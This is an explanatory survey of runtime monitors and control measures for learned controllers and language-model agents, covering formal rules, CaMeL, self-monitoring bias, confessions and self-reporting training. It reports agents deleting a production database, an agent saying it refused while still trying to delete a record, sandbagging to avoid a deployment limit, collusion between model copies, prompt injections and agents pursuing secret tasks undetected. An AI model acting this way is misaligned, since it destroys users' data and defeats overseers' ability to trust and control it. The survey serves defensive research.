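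The obstacle detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may stop for one beside the road. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the lane markings that the learned system detects. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those further to the side.

Safety standards normally forbid a monitor to use unverified information like this. Bansal and colleagues argue that a monitor may use it if it comes from a function that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Otherwise, one error could hide an obstacle from both detectors, for example if both used the same learned software to clean up the sensor data. Such a common-cause failure would invalidate the original guarantee.

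They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands the learned driver had given on an empty road.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane markings | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

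With the obstacle in its lane, the car never completed the route under either monitor, because the run ended when the car stopped. In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the planning software so that the car could steer around it. The car then finished 29 of 39 runs.

The guarantee assumes that the lane markings are correct, the sensors work, and any obstacles are either still or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. Bansal and colleagues defend the lane assumption by pointing out that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like one with faulty brakes.

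Their definition of independence still leaves a gap, because two functions can be independent in this sense and use the same camera. In the experiments, the same network produced both the lane markings and the obstacle detections. Fog or glare could plausibly spoil both. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane error alone makes the car's plan unsafe, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if the monitor doesn't catch it, and $f_3$ the probability that a lane error makes the monitor fail. If lane and obstacle detection are both wrong, the probability of an unsafe plan is

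$$f_1 \text{ with Perception Simplex, and } f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3 \text{ with Synergistic Simplex.}$$

For example, with $f_1 = 0.2$, $f_2 = 0.8$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, the probability rises from 20% to 52%. Without any monitor it would be 84%. Bansal and colleagues correctly say that neither design guarantees safety in this case, but the new one is still more dangerous. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the two errors occur together, which the experiments didn't measure.

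Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, expect the same difficulty in machines that use large pretrained models to describe a scene. Errors in perception carry over into the description, so the monitor may check a wrong description. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its data are missing, inconsistent or too uncertain. The monitor could then slow or stop the machine. As with Crenshaw's model cars, this helps only if the software can detect which of its reports are unreliable.

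### A model of motion and a safe stop

Even with these difficulties, robots and vehicles are relatively well suited to this kind of monitor, because engineers can usually predict their motion over a short time and give them a safe fallback action.

| System | What the prediction uses | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Rover (Phan and colleagues) | Speed and maximum braking | Stop, then turn in a safe direction |
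| Artificial pancreas (Phan and colleagues) | Equations for insulin and blood sugar | Turn off the pump |
| Group of F-16s (Mehmood and colleagues) | A flight simulation with 16 variables per aircraft | Follow the last safe plan, initially flying in circles |
| Pendulum (Nesti and colleagues) | Equations of motion | A simple balancing controller |
| Car (Bansal and colleagues) | Speed and stopping distance | Brake to a stop |

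The predictions work because physical objects can't change position instantly. A car's position a tenth of a second from now depends on its speed and on how hard it can accelerate, brake or turn, regardless of the commands its network sends. The equations have limits. The model Musau and colleagues use for their small racing car, for example, is usually accurate only below about 5 m/s.

Stopping is often safe, but a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Mehmood and colleagues therefore suggest that a backup plan should first steer the car to the side of the road. Their F-16s can't stop, so they began with a backup plan to circle. Turning off the insulin pump works only if the patient hasn't already received too much insulin.

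A software agent's actions have no comparable speed limit. A single command deleted PocketOS's database, and stopping the agent afterwards would not have brought the data back.

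## Formal rules enforced on language-model agents

In runtime verification, a monitor records each tool call a software agent makes and compares the sequence with a rule. The monitor has no equivalent of a car's speed from which to predict the agent's next state. The method gives strong guarantees about the run that took place, as *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) explains, but proves nothing about paths the agent didn't take. It works however the agent chooses its actions, provided the rule is precise and the software can recognise the events the rule covers.

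### One rule as a formula and as an automaton

Take an office assistant that reads files and sends email. Its rule is that after reading a confidential file, it must send nothing outside the company until a person approves. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, expresses the rule as

$$\Box\,\big(\text{read} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{send}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{approve})\big).$$

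The box means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". W means "weak until", so sending is forbidden until approval comes, even if it never does. The ordinary "until" would also require approval to come eventually, so an agent that read the file and finished its work without approval would break the rule even if it sent nothing.

A three-state automaton does the same job. The table gives the next state for each event.

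| Current state | Read | Send | Approve | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Locked | Open | Open | Open |
| Locked | Locked | Violated | Open | Locked |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Here it is on a short trace:

| Step | Event | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent emails a customer a delivery date | Open |
| 2 | The manager says the outside accountant may have a payroll summary | Open |
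| 3 | The agent opens the confidential payroll file | Locked |
| 4 | The agent writes a summary | Locked |
| 5 | The agent emails the summary to the accountant | Violated |

A monitor that only raises alarms would raise one at step 5. A monitor that enforces the rule would check the email before it went out, block it and stay in the locked state.

The manager had approved this exact email, but the approval didn't count because it came before the read. If it had come after step 4, it would have allowed everything that followed, including an email to a stranger. The automaton implements the rule correctly in both cases, but the rule isn't quite what the company wanted.

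### Which rules a monitor can check or enforce

While an agent is still running, its trace is unfinished, and a monitor often can't tell yet whether a rule holds. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced three verdicts for this situation in 2006, and Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply them to language-model agents. For a trace $u$ and a rule $\varphi$, the verdict is

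$$\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if every continuation of } u \text{ violates } \varphi,\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A monitor can detect a violation of the email rule but can never confirm that the rule is satisfied, because the agent could always read another file and send its contents. For "the agent eventually files a report", a monitor can confirm satisfaction once the report exists, but it can never confirm a violation, because the agent could still file one later. For "the agent eventually pays every invoice", it can confirm neither, because the agent might still pay an overdue invoice, and a new one might arrive after it has paid the last.

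In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a bad one can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. One of his examples is an automaton much like the one above, without the approval. Any violation of a safety property occurs after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A requirement to pay an invoice eventually is different because an agent that hasn't paid can still do so. If the monitor stopped the agent before it paid, the invoice would stay unpaid.

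Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a mail gateway can detect that an agent has missed a 30-day deadline for deleting a customer's data, but it can't enforce the deadline, because blocking messages doesn't stop time from passing.

Deadlines make "eventually" rules possible to monitor. Schneider's example is access to a shared resource, where "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety property once the wait has a fixed limit. Designers can also tie an agent's duty to the end of its task, for example by forbidding it to finish while an incident ticket is open. The monitor can then block the agent from finishing, but it can't make the agent resolve the incident.

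Secrecy is even harder to enforce. As Schneider explains, no monitor that checks single runs can enforce it exactly, because whether information leaks depends partly on what would happen in other possible runs. Suppose an agent reads a confidential plan for layoffs and then announces that the office party is on Friday. The message reveals nothing if the agent would have chosen Friday anyway, but if it would have chosen Thursday had no layoffs been planned, someone who knew this could work out the secret. The trace is the same in both cases. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy, such as "send nothing after reading", which also blocks harmless messages.

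### Checking each action before it runs

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules for agents, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model re-examine its plan. The software can check rules before each action, after each result and when the agent tries to finish. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds on average, while a coding agent's run took about 25 seconds.

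The first test gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Most of the unflagged cases came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the rule was meant to detect. Without those categories, the share is 91%, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, and the test included no ordinary programming tasks, so the results give little evidence of how well the rules would catch new risks or how often they would raise false alarms in daily work.

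The second test used a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third test used a self-driving system, with rules adapted from an earlier project on the same violations. The system complied with the law in all eight scenarios.

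### Predicting trouble before it starts

Some dangers build up through individually harmless steps. A household robot might put water on to boil and then leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel. If the rule is that it must not be away for more than ten minutes with the stove on, a monitor that intervenes only after a violation is too late.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the danger in advance. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination is a state. The software records many runs and counts how often each state follows another. In one example, 31 of 184 steps from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. The chance $p(s)$ of never reaching an unsafe state from state $s$ then satisfies

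$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,p(s'), \qquad p(\text{unsafe}) = 0,$$

with $p = 1$ for states that can never lead to an unsafe one. When $p(s)$ falls below a threshold, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows the results for a household agent running GPT-4o-mini.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
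| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm, mainly because it stopped the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent did better on both measures than halting it at 0.5. But the agent can ignore a warning and continue, so this result depends on the agent cooperating.

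The researchers also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. A threshold of 0.7 gave the longest average warning before a violation, 38.66 seconds, but the false alarm rate on safe drives was 100%. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in three of the seven dangerous scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation.

With enough recorded runs, the method gives a statistical bound on the error in $p(s)$. Wang and Wei calculate that limiting the error to 0.1 with 95% confidence requires at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household tasks. They used only 30 per scenario, so the bound doesn't cover these experiments. The bound also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. A language-model agent's next action can depend on anything in its conversation so far, and a handful of yes-or-no facts may leave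 out information that affects it.

### Models label, logic keeps track

It might seem simpler to give a language model the log and the rules and ask whether the agent complied. Alamdari and colleagues tested this against a division of labour in which a model labels the events at each step and ordinary code applies the rule. The code rewrites the formula after every step so that it states what the rest of the run must satisfy. After a confidential read, the email rule becomes

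$$(\neg\,\text{send}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{approve}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,\big(\text{read} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{send}\;\mathsf{W}\;\text{approve})\big).$$

An approval removes the first part of the formula, and a forbidden send makes the whole formula false. The resulting formulas correspond to the automaton's three states. Rewriting the formula lets engineers add or remove rules during a run, and the remaining formula shows which rule is at risk of being broken.

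The test logs came from agents delivering packages, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated environments. Combining the logic with small models that only labelled events matched or beat using much larger models as judges without the logic. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help, which suggests their main difficulty was tracking order and timing.

A second experiment isolated that difficulty with made-up traces, in which each step mentioned an animal, a shape, a colour and a number. Models had to say whether one event occurred and another followed later. The researchers varied the gap between the events from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and fell to nearly random answers. Frontier models stayed accurate on this simple rule but got worse as the gap grew on a complex rule with many alternative sequences. More rules and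 more facts per step also lowered accuracy. Writing the rule more precisely or adding the formula did not consistently improve it.

The strongest models in these tests, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so current models may handle longer gaps. The tested models also worked without tools. A current agent could write a short program to check the trace, but then code would again be doing the tracking instead of the model.

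The same system can intervene. It samples the agent's possible next three steps and estimates the risk of a violation. If the risk is too high, it does one of three things: it picks the best of five alternative actions, adds the remaining formula to the prompt in plain English, or lets a copy of the model, instructed only to obey the rules, choose the action. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss of task reward. The best method varied, so a designer would have to test them on the agent being monitored.

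### The gap between an event and its meaning

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor never wrongly reports a rule as violated or satisfied if the labels are perfect. In their tests, labelling accuracy was 98–99% in the science environment but only 77–79% in the delivery environment.

Even small labelling errors add up. Suppose a classifier has to label both the confidential read and the outside send, and independently misses 5% of each. The monitor catches a violation only if the classifier labels both, so the miss rate is

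$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%,$$

although the automaton is correct. If the two misses always happened together, the rate would be 5%, and if they never did, 10%.

A false approval can be worse, because it lets the agent send without the approval the rule requires. If a classifier mistook 1% of ordinary messages for approvals, and 50 messages arrived between the read and the send, the chance of at least one false approval would be $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. This is a good reason to record approvals with a button instead of inferring them from conversation.

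Code can label some events without a classifier, but it may miss what they mean. A simple check for file deletion looks for particular commands in a program's text. A rule about deleting local files would not have applied to the PocketOS agent, because it deleted a storage volume through a request to Railway. Rules about confidential information have the same problem, since the contents of a protected file may also be in a backup, a database or the agent's own notes.

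Putting the check in the service that carries out the action often helps. Railway's servers, for example, can detect a volume deletion however the agent came to request it, but they cannot determine whether the user wanted it.

### CaMeL and untrusted data

Labelling is harder still when someone has written a web page or an email to mislead the agent. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design from 2025, doesn't try to recognise malicious text. It tracks where data came from and limits what the agent can do with it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

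1. A privileged model turns the user's trusted request into a plan, written as a short program.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the values the plan needs.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses it.

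For example, a plan might read a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's address there, and send Bob the message "Meeting at 3pm". A message planted in the channel could change the address that the quarantined model returns, but it couldn't make the agent delete a file, because the plan contains no such step. A policy that accepts only recipient addresses from trusted sources would block the message to the changed address.

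If the interpreter, tags and policies are correct, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't rewrite the plan or add steps to it, and that no tool call runs with arguments the policy forbids. It doesn't guarantee that the values are true or that the plan is wise. If the policy allows any address within the company, a planted message could still redirect Bob's invitation to a colleague. If the plan chooses between two steps based on an extracted value, planted text can influence the choice. Nobody planted instructions in the PocketOS case, so separating the plan from untrusted text wouldn't by itself have prevented the deletion, though a policy against using tokens found in files might have.

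*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite for planted instructions, with comparable task performance. CaMeL is also more selective than a sandbox that can only allow or forbid email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that once a sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still cause the agent to send out sensitive data. The same paper warns that writing plans in Python makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow, partly because errors can change which code runs next.

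CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, as the plan runs. If the plan lacks a required approval, the agent may do a lot of work before a policy blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole plan before it starts. They convert it into a finite-state model, which a program called a model checker searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan.

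This makes some "eventually" rules enforceable, such as requiring every path to end with the incident ticket closed or escalated. Schneider's limit doesn't apply, because the checker has the whole program and doesn't have to wait for events. The method treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it can reject safe plans. It also needs a plan in advance, and many agents don't have one because they decide each step after seeing the result of the last.

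### When an email can't be unsent

In the Simplex architecture, a verified safe controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The obvious equivalent for a software agent is to do nothing, which usually works if the harmful action hasn't happened yet. But no controller can bring back an email once it has been sent, so the monitor has to act on the command before it runs.

Doing nothing can also be harmful, for example if an agent stops halfway through moving customer records, or after charging a card but before placing the order. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes how to adapt ideas like Simplex to agents controlled by language models as an open question. The rule-following copy used by Alamdari and colleagues is one possible substitute, but it is the same model with different instructions, and nobody has verified it.

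In practice, designers choose among more modest responses.

| Response | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Single actions that nobody can undo | Can leave a task half finished, and the agent may try another route |
| Pause the action | Emails, payments and deletions that can wait | Only helps if someone looks during the delay |
| Roll back afterwards | Files and databases with saved copies | Can't recall information or reverse what outsiders have done with it |
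| Ask a person | Actions that depend on what the user wants | Slow, and people may start approving without reading |

An agent may keep trying to complete a forbidden task after one action is blocked, even if it agrees to stop. Yu and colleagues asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent refused in its text, then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. The researchers saw similar behaviour in several models, including GPT-4o. They propose a supervisor that compares what the agent declares with what it does and can forcibly end the run. Applied afterwards to the recorded failures, it would have caught every violation and raised no false alarms on the harmless cases. The experiment had only four tasks, one of them harmless.

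Pausing is the most promising response for email because the software can hold outgoing messages in a queue and release them after approval or a delay. A monitor that can delay actions can enforce some rules that a monitor that can only stop the agent can't. For example, it could hold all the messages in a transaction until the last required step is complete.

Asking a person is often the only way to find out whether an action is wanted, but it doesn't scale well. The Therac-25's operators learned to dismiss frequent alarms, and an agent that asks about every email will probably teach its users to do the same. It makes sense to ask only about actions that can't be delayed or undone.

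Whether an action can be undone often depends on how engineers built the service. Railway, for example, at first delayed deletions only on its website. Engineers have to calculate a car's recoverable region from its brakes and the road, but they can often enlarge the region for software by adding a delay or a backup.

### Nobody can write all the rules

The most serious objection to this approach is that its rules cover only the dangers someone thought of. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might fail, and that no single layer of rules has all the necessary information at the right time. In their example, a care robot's plan to visit three rooms may satisfy every policy, but the plan is checked before the robot has observed that one of the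 rooms is closed for a clinical procedure.

One way to handle unforeseen dangers is to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. The household robot's pouring rule, for example, allows it to pour only onto approved objects such as houseplants. Such a rule usually blocks actions that nobody foresaw, including useful ones. This approach suits an agent with a narrow job much better than a general assistant.

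One rule can also cover many dangers if it concerns the action that does the damage. The pouring rule alone prevented 96 dangerous scenarios, and 12 rules handled all 250 of the robot's risk cases. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the test cases follow similar patterns. But Railway's deletion delay also covers many dangers with one rule.

Models could also write the rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, generate them from a few examples. For the household robot, 95.56% of what the rules flagged was dangerous (precision), but they caught only 70.96% of the dangers (recall). One rule missed the danger of heating a kettle full of wine, while another banned pouring altogether. For the coding agent, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky code but sometimes protected only the files named in the examples. Newer models would probably write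 better rules, but someone still has to check that the rules match what the company intended.

Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all of their rules, so engineers can add a rule after each incident without redesigning the others. But each rule added this way comes too late to prevent the incident that prompted it, and may block more legitimate work.

Bensalem and colleagues themselves would use three layers, which check the plan, then the current situation, then the execution. If layer $i$ meets its guarantee with probability $p_i$, all three do so with probability at least

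$$1 - \sum_i (1 - p_i),$$

even if their failures are related. Three layers at 99% would give at least 97%. However, each figure covers only the property that its layer checks, so a danger missing from all three specifications doesn't appear in the calculation. The authors also list estimating these probabilities from real agent runs as an open problem, because the steps of a run aren't independent samples.

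The objection therefore refutes any claim that rules alone can make a general agent safe, but it is much weaker against a rule that protects one database or one outgoing mail queue. To enforce such a rule, engineers need to cover every route to the restricted action, and there are far fewer routes than reasons an agent might have for taking it.

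## Models judging and reporting their own actions

A language model can judge actions that nobody wrote a rule for, and the easiest model to use is the agent itself. The developer only has to add a question to the conversation, such as how risky the last command was, and the software can reuse most of the computation from the earlier text. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models tend to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own.

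### The same action in different places

Khullar and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions in three setups. In the baseline, the action appeared in a turn labelled as the user's at the start of a new conversation. In the second, it appeared in an earlier turn labelled as the assistant's, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

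One test used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. The models wrote patches, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In another test, the researchers added comments to the code that appeared to come from its maintainers and encouraged the models to write something insecure. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed these comments, then asked models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. They also tested computer use in scenarios such as phishing emails and a simulated company whose AI assistant could leak confidential documents.

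To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones, they used the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold, but the area under it has a simpler meaning. Pick one passing patch and one failing patch at random. The AUROC is the probability that the passing patch has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half:

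$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}}).$$

A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random ratings give 0.5. For example, suppose three passing patches are rated 9, 8 and 6, and two failing ones are rated 7 and 3. The passing patch is rated higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. If the failing patches' ratings rise to 8 and 7, the passing patch is rated higher in only three pairs and tied in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC drops to about 0.58. Raising all five ratings by the same amount would not change the AUROC.

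When the monitor rated its own patches in a fresh context, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it ranked about 1% of pairs in the wrong order. AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8% of pairs) when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and to 0.89 (about 11%) when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

Agents' ratings of their own patches rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so most of the extra confidence was misplaced. An agent might still have good reasons to rate its own patch highly, since it has information about how it arrived at the patch.

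In one code-risk setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction if the patch appeared as its own work. How much this matters depends on the starting rate, since approvals could rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. Some individual ratings also reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

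Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, another model or nobody. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

The researchers also varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias did weaken in some cases, perhaps because longer reasoning made the conversation look less like one the model would have produced itself.

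### Why tests on other models' work are too optimistic

The monitor's AUROC on another model's code stayed at 0.99 even when the software presented that code as the monitor's own. Khullar and colleagues infer that models somehow recognise their own work, since a badly worded prompt would have distorted the ratings of every model's code.

This can mislead developers, who often test monitors on a fixed collection of examples. Suppose a developer collects patches by people and other models, finds that the monitor almost never rates a failing patch 8 or more, and makes 8 the threshold for approval. That result is accurate for the patches tested, but in use the monitor rates its own failing patches more generously, so more of them pass.

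The computer-use scenarios were a partial exception. Their actions were prewritten, yet some models still rated them as less risky when they appeared in an assistant turn. A test with prewritten actions can therefore reveal the bias, but a good result doesn't rule it out.

Testing a self-monitor properly requires harmful actions that the model itself took. Such actions are scarce for the most serious kinds of harm, and Khullar and colleagues could study them only to a limited extent. Their tasks were also short and simple, so it's unclear how large the bias would be after hours of work in one session.

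### How far a fresh context helps

The monitor that scored 0.99 in a fresh context had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the one that scored 0.89. Moving the patch to a new conversation was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy. A monitor's independence therefore depends partly on how the work is presented to it. The older systems had no close equivalent. A second copy of the Therac-25's program, given the same keystrokes at the same speed, would have failed in the same way.

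The gain may be smaller for other kinds of review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reports an experiment on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Song scored each review by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of reported errors that were real) and recall $R$ (the share of real errors that the review reported):

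$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reports that Claude scored 28.6% when it reviewed its work in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session that produced it, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the same session scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a fresh review. An earlier version of the paper claimed a larger advantage for fresh sessions, but much of that advantage came from the first of three runs.

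These results don't necessarily conflict with the self-attribution study. The errors in Song's study were planted, so the model was not judging its own mistakes, and the bias is usually weaker on other people's work. Also, only the same-session reviewer had the original request. Song warns that the records of Claude's reviews are transcriptions without the raw output, so the small differences deserve particular caution.

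A fresh context also doesn't remove blind spots from training. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

Using a copy of the agent as its monitor also doesn't help when both read the same planted instruction or work from the same vague request. The copy may also share the agent's goal, and researchers worry that a model with a hidden goal could recognise another copy's work and deliberately approve it, which they call collusion. Khullar and colleagues found similar leniency in models that probably had no plan to collude. Lenient ratings are therefore weak evidence of collusion, and ruling out a hidden goal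 doesn't make a self-monitor reliable.

Starting with a new copy also gives up the main advantage of self-monitoring, because the copy lacks what the agent learned during the task unless the software passes it on.

### Rewarding a separate report for honesty

In December 2025, OpenAI published a method for training models to report their own misbehaviour. The paper is *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, and OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) summarises it. A confession is a second output, which the software requests after the model has given its main answer. It contains:

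- every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met;
- an assessment of whether the answer met each one, with evidence;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. Developers don't need to tell the judge in advance whether the model broke a rule, so they can use the method on ordinary training tasks.

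In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, but the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had missed the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and other misbehaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is lower than the miss rate, because the denominator includes cases where the model behaved well:

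$$P(\text{misbehaves and stays silent}) = P(\text{misbehaves})\,P(\text{stays silent} \mid \text{misbehaves}).$$

For example, if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, an overall failure rate of 4.4% would mean it failed to report 11% of its misbehaviour. Almost all the failures came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't detect its own mistake.

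Confessions come after the answer, so they can't prevent harm that the answer or action has already done. They could still be useful as a tripwire between steps, for example by stopping an agent before its next action.

### Why confessing might be easier than lying

It seems odd to trust one judge's reward for honesty when models learn to cheat another's reward for good answers. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the incentives differ. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution. Cheating earns more. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. Let $q$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and $d$ the probability that it accepts a false denial. The confession reward favours honesty when

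$$q > d.$$

Even a judge that accepts half of all false denials will do, as long as it accepts more than half of honest confessions.

The word-count task supports this. The researchers used the same weak judge for the model's answers and its confessions. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly every failure.

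The argument is weaker for misbehaviour that is hard to detect and hard to explain. Suppose the judge misses a subtle act of tampering 99% of the time, but accepts an honest explanation of it only 95% of the time. Then $d$ is larger than $q$, and training rewards silence. A stronger judge would help, but it would have to detect much of what the confession was supposed to reveal. The method is therefore most promising for misbehaviour that is easy to verify once someone has pointed it out.

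Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective, rather than say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed little. Confessions got worse on one test, which gave the model an incentive to do badly because the prompt said developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In many of the cases the confessions missed, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid crossing that limit. An overseer who read only the confession might conclude that the model lacked the skill.

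### What the model can report that an outsider can't

During a confession, the model still has access to the internal activity that produced its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues hope this access improves the confession, but they had not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own work than on another model's. A confession also has the model look back on its own turn, which is the setup that produced the self-attribution bias. The models that showed this bias had no special training in honest reporting, so it is unclear whether the better access outweighs the bias.

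Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found little sign that models have special knowledge of themselves. They measured how often 12 model configurations showed certain behaviors in nine evaluations, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the models to predict these rates. The table shows how well the predictions matched changes in a model's rate of misbehavior across situations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

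| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |

The models seemed to know how AI assistants usually behave but to know little about how they themselves differed. They also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

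These were predictions, whereas a confession describes something the model has just done. The result is strong evidence against relying on an agent's promise not to delete anything, but weaker evidence about whether it can report a deletion afterwards.

### Training an agent to raise the alarm

*Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that self-reports can add to outside monitoring. The researchers trained agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. The training examples came from 45 artificial environments in which an agent did a user's task while secretly pursuing a second one. The researchers inserted a call to the tool beside each action that served the secret task, then trained the agent on about 400 pairs of examples.

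They tested the agents in 15 new environments, including programming, system administration and office work. Their main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful task undetected.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

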